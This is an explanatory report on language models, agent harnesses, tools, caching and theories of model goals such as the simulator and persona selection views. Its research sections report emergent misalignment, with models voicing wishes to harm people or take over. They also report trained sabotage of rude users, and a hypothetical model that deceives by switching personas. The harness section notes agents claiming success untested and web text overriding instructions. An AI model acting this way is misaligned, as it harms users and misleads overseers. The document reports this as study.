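# How language models become autonomous agents, and what happens when millions are deployed

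## What is a language model, and what counts as an agent?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text is likely to come next. Language models power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies also use them to build AI agents, which are systems that search the web, edit files, send messages or buy things in pursuit of a goal that a person has set. The model inside an agent still only produces text, but developers give it extra training and connect it to software that carries out the actions described in that text. Developers can run many copies of the same model, so once they have turned a model into an agent, they can run a very large number of agents at once.

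### Predicting the next token

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and gives each token its own number. In Hugging Face's *Next token prediction with GPT*, the text "One, two," becomes 3198, 11, 734 and 11, where 11 is the comma. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes in these numbers and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including 39.71% to the token for "three". Software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. Always picking the most likely token can make the text formulaic, according to *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, so developers leave some randomness in the choice. The same question can therefore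 get different answers.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a strength, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field by more than 100 experts, calls a weight. Training sets the weights, starting with a phase called pre-training. The model receives the opening of a real document and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm compares these with the token that comes next in the document, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. GPT-2's error on "three" is −ln(0.3971), about 0.92, and it would fall to about 0.22 if more training raised the probability to 80%. Nobody has to label the text, because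 the document supplies the correct token. Developers repeat this step over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce what is called a base model.

Learning to predict text teaches a model more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To predict the rest well, a model needs the method of long multiplication. But a base model is awkward to use, because it continues documents and treats a request as more text to continue. CSET points out that a base model may well write a Python function after a sentence announcing one, but will likely produce nothing useful after a polite instruction to write one.

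Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining a persona, a character whose words the model can produce. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. After post-training, the weights stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, and everyone who uses a given version uses the same weights.

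### What a single call does

Engineers refer to one run of a trained model, from prompt to finished reply, as a call. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a complete example. The input to Claude Opus 5.5 is "Hello, Claude", and the output is "Hello!", with a note that the exchange used 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens. The call edits no files, contacts nobody and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a person asks a model on its own to email their landlord, it will write the text of an email, and perhaps a sentence saying the email was sent, but it won't send anything.

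A model also keeps no memory between calls and starts from the same blank slate every time, as the programmer Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. It appears to remember in a chat window because the software stores the conversation and resends all of it with each new message. If every exchange adds 100 tokens, the tenth request carries about 1,000 tokens and the ten requests together carry about 5,500, most of them repeats. Each model's context window limits how large a request can get. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines this window as the maximum number of tokens for one call, counting input and output together.

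Two conversations with the same model therefore share only the weights. Each is an instance, which means one running copy of the model with its own context, instructions and history. If one instance answers as a patient tutor and another as a brisk tax adviser, the difference comes from the text in each context (and some chance in picking tokens).

### The loop that makes an agent

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasizes the result. Anthropic's requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools, which emphasizes who decides the steps. Older definitions are broader. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven definitions,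 including one from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook that covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Because definitions differ, one laboratory may test a program that calls a single tool while another tests a program that pursues an objective through many steps, and both will publish findings about "agents".

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, defines an agent by a loop of three steps. The model plans how to make progress on the task. The system acts, using whatever tools it has. It then observes the outcome, which goes back to the model as fresh input, and the loop begins again. One can check whether a system meets this definition by looking at its software.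 A system without the loop is not an agent on this definition, however capable its model. The report uses "plan" to mean only that the model produces output people would associate with planning if it came from a person, without implying understanding or intent.

A single call to a model cannot loop, so software outside the model, called the harness, runs the loop. The harness picks out the model's tool calls (structured requests to do something, such as read a file), carries them out and returns the results. Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" for the other software around the model, such as its memory and particular tools. Below, we use "scaffolding" slightly more broadly to mean all the software that turns a model into an agent, including the harness.

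### Degrees of agency

The loop determines whether a system is an agent, but agents differ greatly in how much they can do and how freely they can act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes agents by their autonomy, the complexity of their goals, and their action space, which is the range of actions they can take.

Autonomy is an agent's capacity to carry out tasks without outside direction, chiefly from its principal (the person or organisation it acts for). How autonomous an agent is depends on its configuration. Stein observes that voice assistants such as Siri turn to the user for most steps, whereas a user can set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to take many steps from one prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from 0, where the principal dictates every act, to 5, where nobody oversees the system. At grade 3, the system does most tasks alone but returns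 to the principal for critical decisions.

Goals vary in complexity. Flicking a light switch is a simpler goal than choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. A complex goal breaks into subgoals, which may compete with one another or need to be done in a certain order. How complex a goal an agent can handle depends on how well the model chooses steps and whether its context window and memory let it keep track of the task. One rough measure of complexity is how long a person would need to do the same task.

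A model's tools determine which actions it can take. ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool that connects to it. Some tools are narrow, such as one that sends a cryptocurrency payment. Others, such as control of a mouse and a web browser, let the model do most of what a person can do at a computer.

Since each dimension depends on different components, a developer can change one and leave the others mostly unchanged. Adding a payment tool, for example, can widen the action space in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate this with scores for systems that are now old. They replace action space with two dimensions, efficacy (how far a system can change its environment) and generality (how many kinds of task it can handle). ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot, scored 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for complexity of goals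 and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools and stronger reasoning, scored 3, 3, 4 and 3. A Waymo self-driving car scored higher than both on autonomy and efficacy, with 4 for each, but lower on generality, with 2. These scores are judgements, not measurements, but they make it hard to rank systems on a single scale from chatbots to "full" agents.

### Four cases

A chatbot with no tools is not an agent, because it takes no action whose outcome it could observe. It replies, receives the user's answer and replies again, but the user supplies every new turn and nothing happens between turns. Many products called chatbots now have tools, however. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and classes 12 of them as chat applications with agentic tools. To be included, a system had to be able to reliably make at least three tool calls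 on its own, have write access to a computer and choose its own tools. The index distinguishes these systems from chatbots that only search the web, because those mostly retrieve and summarise. The loop definition is more inclusive, since it counts a chatbot that searches, reads the results and decides to search again as an agent, though one with a very small action space.

A fixed workflow that calls a model twice is not an agent, even if it acts on the world. Suppose an insurer's program has a model extract the facts from a claim form, has it draft a letter from those facts, and then posts the letter. A programmer set the order of these steps in advance, so the first output affects what goes into the second call, but not whether that call happens or what follows it. If the programmer let the model inspect its draft, look up a missing document and decide when to stop revising, the workflow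 would start to become an agent. The distinction depends on whether the programmer or the model chooses the next step, and real products fall on both sides of it.

A coding agent is a clear example of an agent. Willison describes one as a language model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and tools in a loop, and thinks a simple version takes a few dozen lines of code. When a user asks it to repair a failing program, the model might request a file, and the harness returns the contents. The model then requests an edit and a test run. If the test fails, the error message goes into the context, and the model uses it to make the next edit. The number of rounds is not fixed in advance, and OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before handing back to the user.

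A thermostat is harder to classify. It senses the temperature, switches the heating and senses the effect, so it both acts and observes, and it is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition. Under the loop definition, it must also plan. Reid and colleagues accept that rule-based automation systems have agentic loops, so a thermostat might qualify. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes thermostats because they only compare the current temperature with a setpoint.

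*Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a sharper test, which is whether a system would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the machine would cool the room. A language model's weights are as fixed as a thermostat's wiring, but a coding agent can still adapt through its context. If a command starts to have the opposite effect, the unexpected result comes back as text, and the model can allow for it in its next plan.

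Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that there is a right answer to whether a thermostat is an agent. One can describe it as a device ("if it is cold, heat") or as an agent ("keep the room near the chosen temperature"), and *Agents and Devices* (2018) finds the two descriptions about equally simple. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that whether any system has agency depends on prior choices about where its boundary lies and which goals count as meaningful; even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could pass for one whose goal is 20 degrees. They may well be right about agency in general, but the difficulty is smaller for systems built on language models because the choice of frame is easy to state: the boundary goes around the model and its scaffolding, and the goal is the task that the principal set. A thermostat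 matches a reading to a switch and plans nothing, so it is not an agent as this report uses the word. It does have a good deal of autonomy, which is an agent-like trait, because it can run for years with nobody watching, though it has only one simple goal and two actions to choose from.

### Many agents, separate or connected

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others know or do. Reid and colleagues call any channel for such effects a link. A link can be a message in ordinary language, a structured request from one program to another, or a folder that several agents read from and write to. Even instances of the same agent, with the same weights and instructions, form a multi-agent system if a link joins them.

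Agents form a multi-agent system when the actions of one affect the inputs of another. If a thousand instances of a tax agent each fill in a different client's return and can see only that client's papers, removing one leaves the inputs to the other 999 unchanged. What the thousand do is the sum of what each would do alone, so they are not a multi-agent system. Two coding agents working on the same program for different employees are one, even if they exchange no messages and have no record of each other. When one renames a file, the other's next command fails and its plan changes, so studying either agent in isolation would not predict how the pair behaves.

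Accidental links like this are common. Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding tools where one agent hands parts of a job to others. But agents working for different people in the same organisation could interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

Separate agents are not necessarily statistically independent. If the thousand tax agents share a model that misreads a certain form, all of them will misread it, though none has influenced another. Stein points out that a flaw in a widely used model passes to every agent built on it. A shared cause and a link between agents can look alike from outside, since both produce many agents doing the same thing at once. They need different remedies, because cutting the links between agents does not fix an error in their shared weights. Shared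 causes and links can also occur together. A thousand agents that manage different strangers' savings may never communicate, but if they all keep money at one bank and react to the same rumour, the first withdrawals leave the bank with less cash to pay the rest.

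## Does a base model already have goals?

Under the loop definition, an agent's goal is the task its principal sets, which leaves open whether the model has aims before anyone gives it a task. In this section, having a goal means preferring some future states to others, reasoning about which actions lead to them, and acting on that reasoning, which is roughly how Marks and colleagues describe agency. Base models show little sign of having goals in this sense. They write convincing text about people who have them, and researchers disagree about what post-training turns that ability into.

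### Modelling the people in a text

Marks and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. She doesn't know that David wants the same job. In the finished story, David protects his own chances by giving her a lukewarm reference. Assigning this ending a high probability requires not just grammar but some internal representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pre-training tends to produce such representations because people's beliefs and aims help to predict what they do next.

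Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this reasoning on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article contains ten statements by a single author and doesn't identify the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, then had it write new ones. About 31% of these fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. Setting that activity to the average for the first type made the network write that type's statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to estimate which type of author was writing, and that estimate affected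 what it wrote next.

Real text is messier, but similar things happen with it. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activity of one unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

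### The simulator view

In September 2022 a writer known as Janus proposed that language models are best understood as simulators. Scott Alexander explains the idea on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by comparing a model to the laws of physics, which determine how events unfold without aiming at any particular outcome. A language model determines how texts unfold in much the same way. On this view the model doesn't want anything, although the characters in the text may.

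In one of Janus's examples, a user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The model could have produced the good answer the first time, but a poor answer was a more likely continuation of the first prompt. The same model can also write both sides of a conflict. If it shared a villain's goal, we wouldn't expect it to write the villain's defeat as readily as the villain's plans.

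*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) adds that the model need not settle on one character. It compares the model to someone who plays twenty questions without picking an object, and just gives answers that fit all the earlier ones. Many objects remain possible at first, and each answer rules some out. In the same way, the first few lines of a conversation fit many possible speakers, and each further line rules some out. Running the model again from the same point may produce a different speaker.

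Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a base model as a whole to believe any particular statement, because the people who wrote its training text disagree with one another. The model represents beliefs only for the people whose words it is predicting. The same seems to apply to goals.

The simulator view would be less plausible if a base model pushed unrelated texts towards the same outcome, whatever the characters in them wanted. Marks and colleagues tested for one such bias with a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. They cut the text off just before the result. One task was a harmless question about dice, and the other was a request for a program to work out how best to poison a city's water. Across 50 versions with different tasks, the base model typically gave each result a probability of around 50%. This is good evidence that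 it did not favour the harmless task, although it could have had other preferences that the test did not measure.

### Turning a base model into an assistant with a prompt

If a base model continues whatever text it receives, you can get help from it by supplying a text in which the next speaker is helpful. Askell, Bai and colleagues did this at Anthropic before ChatGPT existed, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They placed fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's request. In every conversation, an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The model then predicted what this assistant would say next, without any change to its weights.

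Two of the researchers had written the prompt without much planning, and it contained no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour. A character who is consistently polite and careful in fourteen conversations is unlikely to help with a crime in the fifteenth, and the larger models were better at continuing the character. The prompt also improved the programming scores of the two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion weights, but lowered the scores of smaller ones, perhaps by confusing them.

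Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits. A model that imitates a humble, honest expert may still imply that it can book a flight, because people in its training text can book flights. A prompt also takes up space in the context window, so they trained a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original did with it. This mostly worked, although people who compared the two slightly preferred the prompted version. A base model's goal of being helpful can therefore come entirely from the context, and a different set of conversations in the prompt would have produced a character with different goals.

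### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, as Marks and colleagues state it, extends the simulator view to models after post-training. During pre-training a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems. Post-training then draws out one of them, called the Assistant, and refines it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as made from fragments of many speakers, and warns that those fragments may give it values its developers never intended.

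This theory predicts that training a model to give a certain reply to a certain request should make the Assistant more like a character who would reply that way. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They trained several models on replies containing code with security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to requests unrelated to programming. Marks and colleagues report that some expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

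According to the theory, this happens because a person who slips security flaws into someone else's program is more likely than average to be malicious. One can treat this as an update by Bayes' rule, in which a character's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability that such a character would have written the reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a weight of 0.1% on a malicious programmer who writes insecure code 50% of the time, 10% on a careless one who does so 10% of the time, and the rest on a competent one who does so 0.1% of the time. A single insecure reply raises the malicious programmer's weight to only about 4%, because careless programmers are so much more common, but five such replies raise it to about 97%. Real training moves models much less. In the online discussion of the post by Marks and colleagues, one of the authors notes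 that broadly malicious behaviour remains quite rare in these models, though more common than before.

If the explanation is right, the effect should disappear when writing insecure code doesn't reflect badly on the author, and it largely does. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same replies no longer makes the model broadly harmful when the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports the same for code that the prompt presents as educational. This is better evidence than the original finding, because if insecure code simply damaged a model's safety training, the damage should be similar with or without these prompts.

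A critic in the same discussion objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained rather than malicious, so if the models had stayed harmless, the theory's supporters could have said that the models had become more like ordinary bad programmers. The author replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary mistakes, because the model had only a few lines to fill in and those lines always contained a flaw. By the author's estimate, about a sixth of the examples added an unrequested command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. The reply seems right about these examples, but the critic is also right that predictions made in advance are better evidence for a theory. The critic's objection is weaker for a related result, in which models trained to use archaic names for birds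 began to answer other questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for characters in a network's internal activity. They find patterns that appear when a text displays a certain trait, such as sarcasm or secrecy, and strengthen or weaken those patterns to see how the output changes. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o in which training on bad behaviour strengthened a pattern that also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Weakening the pattern reduced the misbehaviour. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activity of several models that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction already existed in the base versions of these models, where it seemed to represent helpful human professionals.

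Later work traces these patterns back further. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, extracted early in pre-training, could still change those traits in the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions in a text were as easy to read from the activity of base models as from the activity of models trained to follow instructions. Post-training seems to reuse much of what was already there, but it also adds some patterns. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of patterns were specific to the post-trained model. Such patterns often relate to behaviour like refusing requests. The true share could be higher if researchers recognise patterns left over from pre-training more easily.

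Shared patterns do not establish that training works by changing how the model represents the Assistant's character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on stories without sabotage, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. Another experiment trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%.

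These results fit the general idea that the Assistant shares something with human characters, and the experimenters found similar effects in a base model. But the stories were about other people, so they gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, and changing the subject to bees is not typical of any familiar type of person. The paper suggests that a habit carries over whenever the model represents two situations as similar. If so, selecting a coherent persona is only part of the explanation.

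The persona selection model would face a clearer problem if a post-trained model had aims unlike those of any character in its training text. There are hints of such differences. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models chose what to practise differently from people, and that telling them to act as human participants had little effect. Marks and colleagues would probably say that the model is playing the part badly. They point out that a character in a novel may get the boiling point of water wrong because the author does not know it. That is a reasonable explanation for arithmetic errors, but it is less convincing if the odd behaviour is skilful and consistently produces the same result.

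### An agent that uses the simulator

Some AI safety researchers accept the simulator view of base models but think reinforcement learning produces an agent that uses the simulator as a source of knowledge and suggestions. For example, a chess network trained to imitate grandmasters will also imitate their mistakes, which training only to win would not reward. If developers then start rewarding the imitator for winning, it does best at first by playing the moves it predicts a grandmaster would play. With more training, it learns when those moves lose games, and eventually it may keep only the grandmaster's knowledge of how the pieces move.

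*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, describes how something similar could happen in language models that reason at length before answering. The simplest way to reason is to propose several answers and choose the best. A persona can influence both steps, because a kind character would neither suggest kicking a baby out of the way to reach a coffee machine nor choose that plan. But proposing and choosing are general skills, and reward can improve them without making the character kinder. The essay is mainly about future systems far more capable than people. The training text contains no real example of such a system, so training would have to extend the character beyond anything in the text, and the result might not keep its original values. One reply to the essay is that a model would not reach that level in one jump, so the motives that training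 had strengthened along the way would mostly persist.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to survive reinforcement learning. First, a language model starts with the ability to simulate many people who plan and pursue goals, whereas chess programs that learned entirely from reward began with random weights and had to develop goal-directed behaviour from nothing. Training tends to adapt what already exists, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. Second, developers reward assistants mainly for things that a helpful, knowledgeable person might do. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. This is an impression from experience rather than a measurement, and they accept that much more reinforcement learning could make the model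 less reliable.

The difference between the two views can be a matter of degree. One commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues predicts that reinforcement learning will gradually distort the Assistant until the distinction between the character and the model stops being useful. Something descended from the Assistant would remain, but it might not resemble anyone in the training text.

One way to separate the views is to change a model's persona and see whether its goals change too. If a model after heavy reinforcement learning pursued different goals on long tasks whenever its instructions gave it a different persona, this would count against an underlying agent with goals of its own. *Story Imprinting* offers a small piece of evidence of this kind. When instructed to be dismissive, the trained assistant switched from talking about bees to talking about crows. But a habit of mentioning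 birds or insects is not a goal, so someone would need to repeat the test with goals that the model pursues over many steps.

### Aims beyond any persona

The model might also have aims that belong to none of its characters. A popular drawing depicts the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a small smiling mask. The RLHF Book traces the drawing to December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch. On the strong version of this view, the model plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. On the opposite view, the model only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters in it. Marks and colleagues compare the model's role in this second view to that of an operating system.

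If the strong version were true, one might expect a post-trained model to pursue its aims even outside conversations with users, but mostly it does not. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued them as if they came from a data file, much as a base model might. This is evidence against a hidden agent with its own goals that is always active, but not against one that acts only in rare circumstances.

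The coin-flip test gave a more surprising result after post-training. In the example with the dice and the poisoned water, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a probability of 88% to the coin result that led to the dice question and 1% to the other, even though it was completing the user's message and not speaking as the Assistant. A strict operating-system view, on which post-training changes only the Assistant, cannot easily explain this. A looser version can, if the Assistant's preferences have spread to everything the model writes. The result also fits the view that the model itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. It does not suggest hidden aims that conflict with the Assistant's, because the model favoured the outcome that the Assistant would have favoured.

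Between these extremes, Marks and colleagues describe a model that has learned to choose among personas in a way that serves an aim none of them has. If developers reward a model for keeping users in conversation, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue attention although none of its characters does. A model could also learn to deceive this way. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob whenever the subject comes up, which would mislead the user even though Bob is telling the truth.

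A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues proposed testing for this by training a detector on the model's internal activity when the Assistant lies, then checking whether the detector also responds when a model misleads by switching characters. If it did not, a developer could find no sign of dishonesty in the Assistant and still have a deceptive product. In its *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same work, Anthropic says it is confident that personas explain an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, and whether the theory will hold for future models.

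## How does software around a model make it act?

Whatever aims a model has after training, it can't pursue them, or anyone else's, until some software carries out what it writes. The main part of that software is a short loop:

```
context = system prompt + tool descriptions + task
repeat at most 300 times:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
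    for each tool call in reply:
        result = output of the call, or an error message
        add result to context
```

The model does its work in the third line, and the harness does everything else. According to *MedicalHarness* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the run ends. The limit on turns varies between products. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 300.

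### Fixing a failing test

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more. A test of the shop's program fails, and a user asks a coding agent to fix the problem. This invented example follows the steps OpenAI describes for its coding agent, Codex.

The harness starts by assembling the context. It first adds a system prompt that describes the model as a coding agent that may change files only in the shop's folder. It then adds tool descriptions, the folder's location and the user's request.

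On the first turn, the model replies with a request to run the tests, written as ordinary text in an agreed format. In a simple example from Willison, the system prompt tells the model to write the tool's name and arguments between two markers, and the harness searches each reply for those markers. In our case, the harness finds the request, runs the tests and adds the output to the context. One test failed because the delivery charge on a $50 order was $4.99 instead of $0.

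On the second turn, the model reads the whole context again, including the test output, and requests a file called `shipping.py`. No such file exists. The harness adds the error message to the context, just as it would have added the file, and calls the model again. On the third turn, the model requests a search for the word "delivery", which finds `rates.py`, and on the fourth it reads that file. The program makes delivery free if the total is more than 50. On the fifth turn, the model requests an edit that changes "more than" to "at least", and on the sixth it runs the tests again, and they all pass. On the seventh turn, the model writes a message to the user explaining the change. The message contains no tool call, so the harness stops the loop.

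*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that agents' repairs succeed when the harness returns a usable signal, such as the error message about `shipping.py`. It also reports that a final check against criteria the model invented often misses real errors. Some harnesses therefore produce extra signals. Fan and colleagues' harness checks every edited Python file for mistakes such as undefined names. It also reminds the model to change its approach after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures.

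A reply without a tool call is only weak evidence that the task is finished, since a model can report success without testing anything. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a set of programming tasks, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. Agents that fail also tend to keep going. The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one, so a harness also needs a limit on turns.

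### Giving the model tools

A tool description consists of a name, a short explanation and a list of arguments. In Codex, the arguments for the tool that runs commands include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness can check a call before running it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists four useful checks: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user needs to approve the call, and whether the file it names is inside the project.

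Extra tools can help a small model but hinder a larger one. Fan and colleagues gave models either eight tools, for jobs such as reading, searching and editing files, or only a command line, which can do all of these jobs if the model knows the commands. They tested both setups on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. With only the command line, the success rate of a small model, Nemotron-3 30B, fell from 25.2% to 10.2%. The much larger Nemotron-3 550B improved from 65.8% to 69.4%, at less than half the cost. The small model often requested tools it no longer had, while the large one combined several operations in a single command.

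Without a shared protocol, each tool needs code to connect it to each harness, so ten harnesses and a hundred tools could require a thousand connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets the makers of a tool write one connection that works with any harness that supports the protocol. They run a program called an MCP server, which lists its tools and their descriptions. The harness copies these descriptions into the context, and when the model calls a tool, the harness sends the server the tool's name and arguments, for example `search` and "otters".

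Since July 2026, each MCP request has carried all the information needed to process it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Any copy of a server can therefore answer any request, which makes it easier to serve many agents. If a tool needs to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, it can return a reference number for the model to include next time. A tool can also reply that it needs the user's confirmation. The harness then asks the user and resends the request with the answer. Connecting a tool through MCP doesn't make it safe. OpenAI notes that the restrictions Codex places on its own command line do not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own.

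Many programs have no such connection, so some agents operate them through the screen. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* describes how. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a left click at position (512, 742). The harness carries it out and sends a new screenshot. To save time, the model can request several actions at once, such as clicking on a search box, typing and taking a screenshot. If one fails, the harness should skip the rest, because otherwise the agent might type into the wrong window. The guide warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and recommends instructing it to examine a screenshot after each step. It also warns that text on a web page can override the user's instructions.

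### The cost of rereading

When the whole context is resent on every turn, the total number of tokens the model reads grows much faster than the number of turns. If the context starts with *b* tokens and each turn adds *c*, the model reads *b* tokens on the first turn, *b* + *c* on the second, and *b* + (*n* − 1)*c* on turn *n*. The total over *n* turns is *nb* + *cn*(*n* − 1)/2. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,500 more per turn, 40 turns come to 80,000 + 1,170,000, or 1.25 million tokens. That is about twenty times the length of the context on the last turn, which is 60,500 tokens. Doubling the number of turns to 80 would nearly quadruple the total, to 4.9 million.

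Caching makes most of this rereading cheaper. The provider can store the intermediate results a model produces as it processes text, usually for a few minutes or hours. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider reuses those results and charges less for that part. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that one vendor charged 28.7% of its normal price for cached tokens and another only 3.3%. In the example, 60,500 tokens would be new and the other 1,189,500 would be repeats. The total would cost as much as about 402,000 tokens at the first vendor's full price, or about 100,000 at the second's. Repeats cost much less with caching, but their cost still grows with the square of the number of turns.

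*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching saved for agents that answered research questions by searching the web. Caching cut costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the savings came from the 10,000-token system prompt, so an agent with a short prompt might save less on a short task. Because the cached text has to match exactly, putting the current time at the start of the system prompt makes the cache useless. An early version of Codex lost some of the benefit because it listed MCP tools in an inconsistent order.

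### Keeping the context short

Caching makes old text cheaper to process but doesn't free space in the context window. A harness can free space by shortening old tool results or having a model summarise them. Fan and colleagues' harness keeps the task and the most recent turns intact. When the context reaches 60% of the usable window, the harness replaces bulky older results with short placeholders. If the context still exceeds 85%, the harness has the model summarise the oldest events.

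Shortening the context matters a lot when the window is small. With a window of 32,000 tokens and no shortening, 78.7% of runs on SWE-bench Verified ran out of space, and shortening methods raised the average success rate by 35.7 percentage points. With 128,000 tokens, they raised it by only 2.7 points. Fan and colleagues also gave models a tool for recovering the full text behind a placeholder, but the models hardly ever used it, and it didn't improve their results.

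Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar pattern with a harness that shortened old results, interrupted repeated failures and corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, a Qwen model solved 72 of 169 tasks with these changes and 43 without them. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the changes made little difference. Lewis made all three changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

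The model can also keep planning notes, a list of steps that it writes and updates through a tool. The harness adds the latest version to the end of the context on every turn. In Fan and colleagues' tests, these notes raised the small Nemotron model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without them, the model ended 68.6% of its runs before editing anything. For the two strongest models, the notes cut costs by about 30% and slightly lowered the success rate, mainly because the models spent less time checking their work after an edit.

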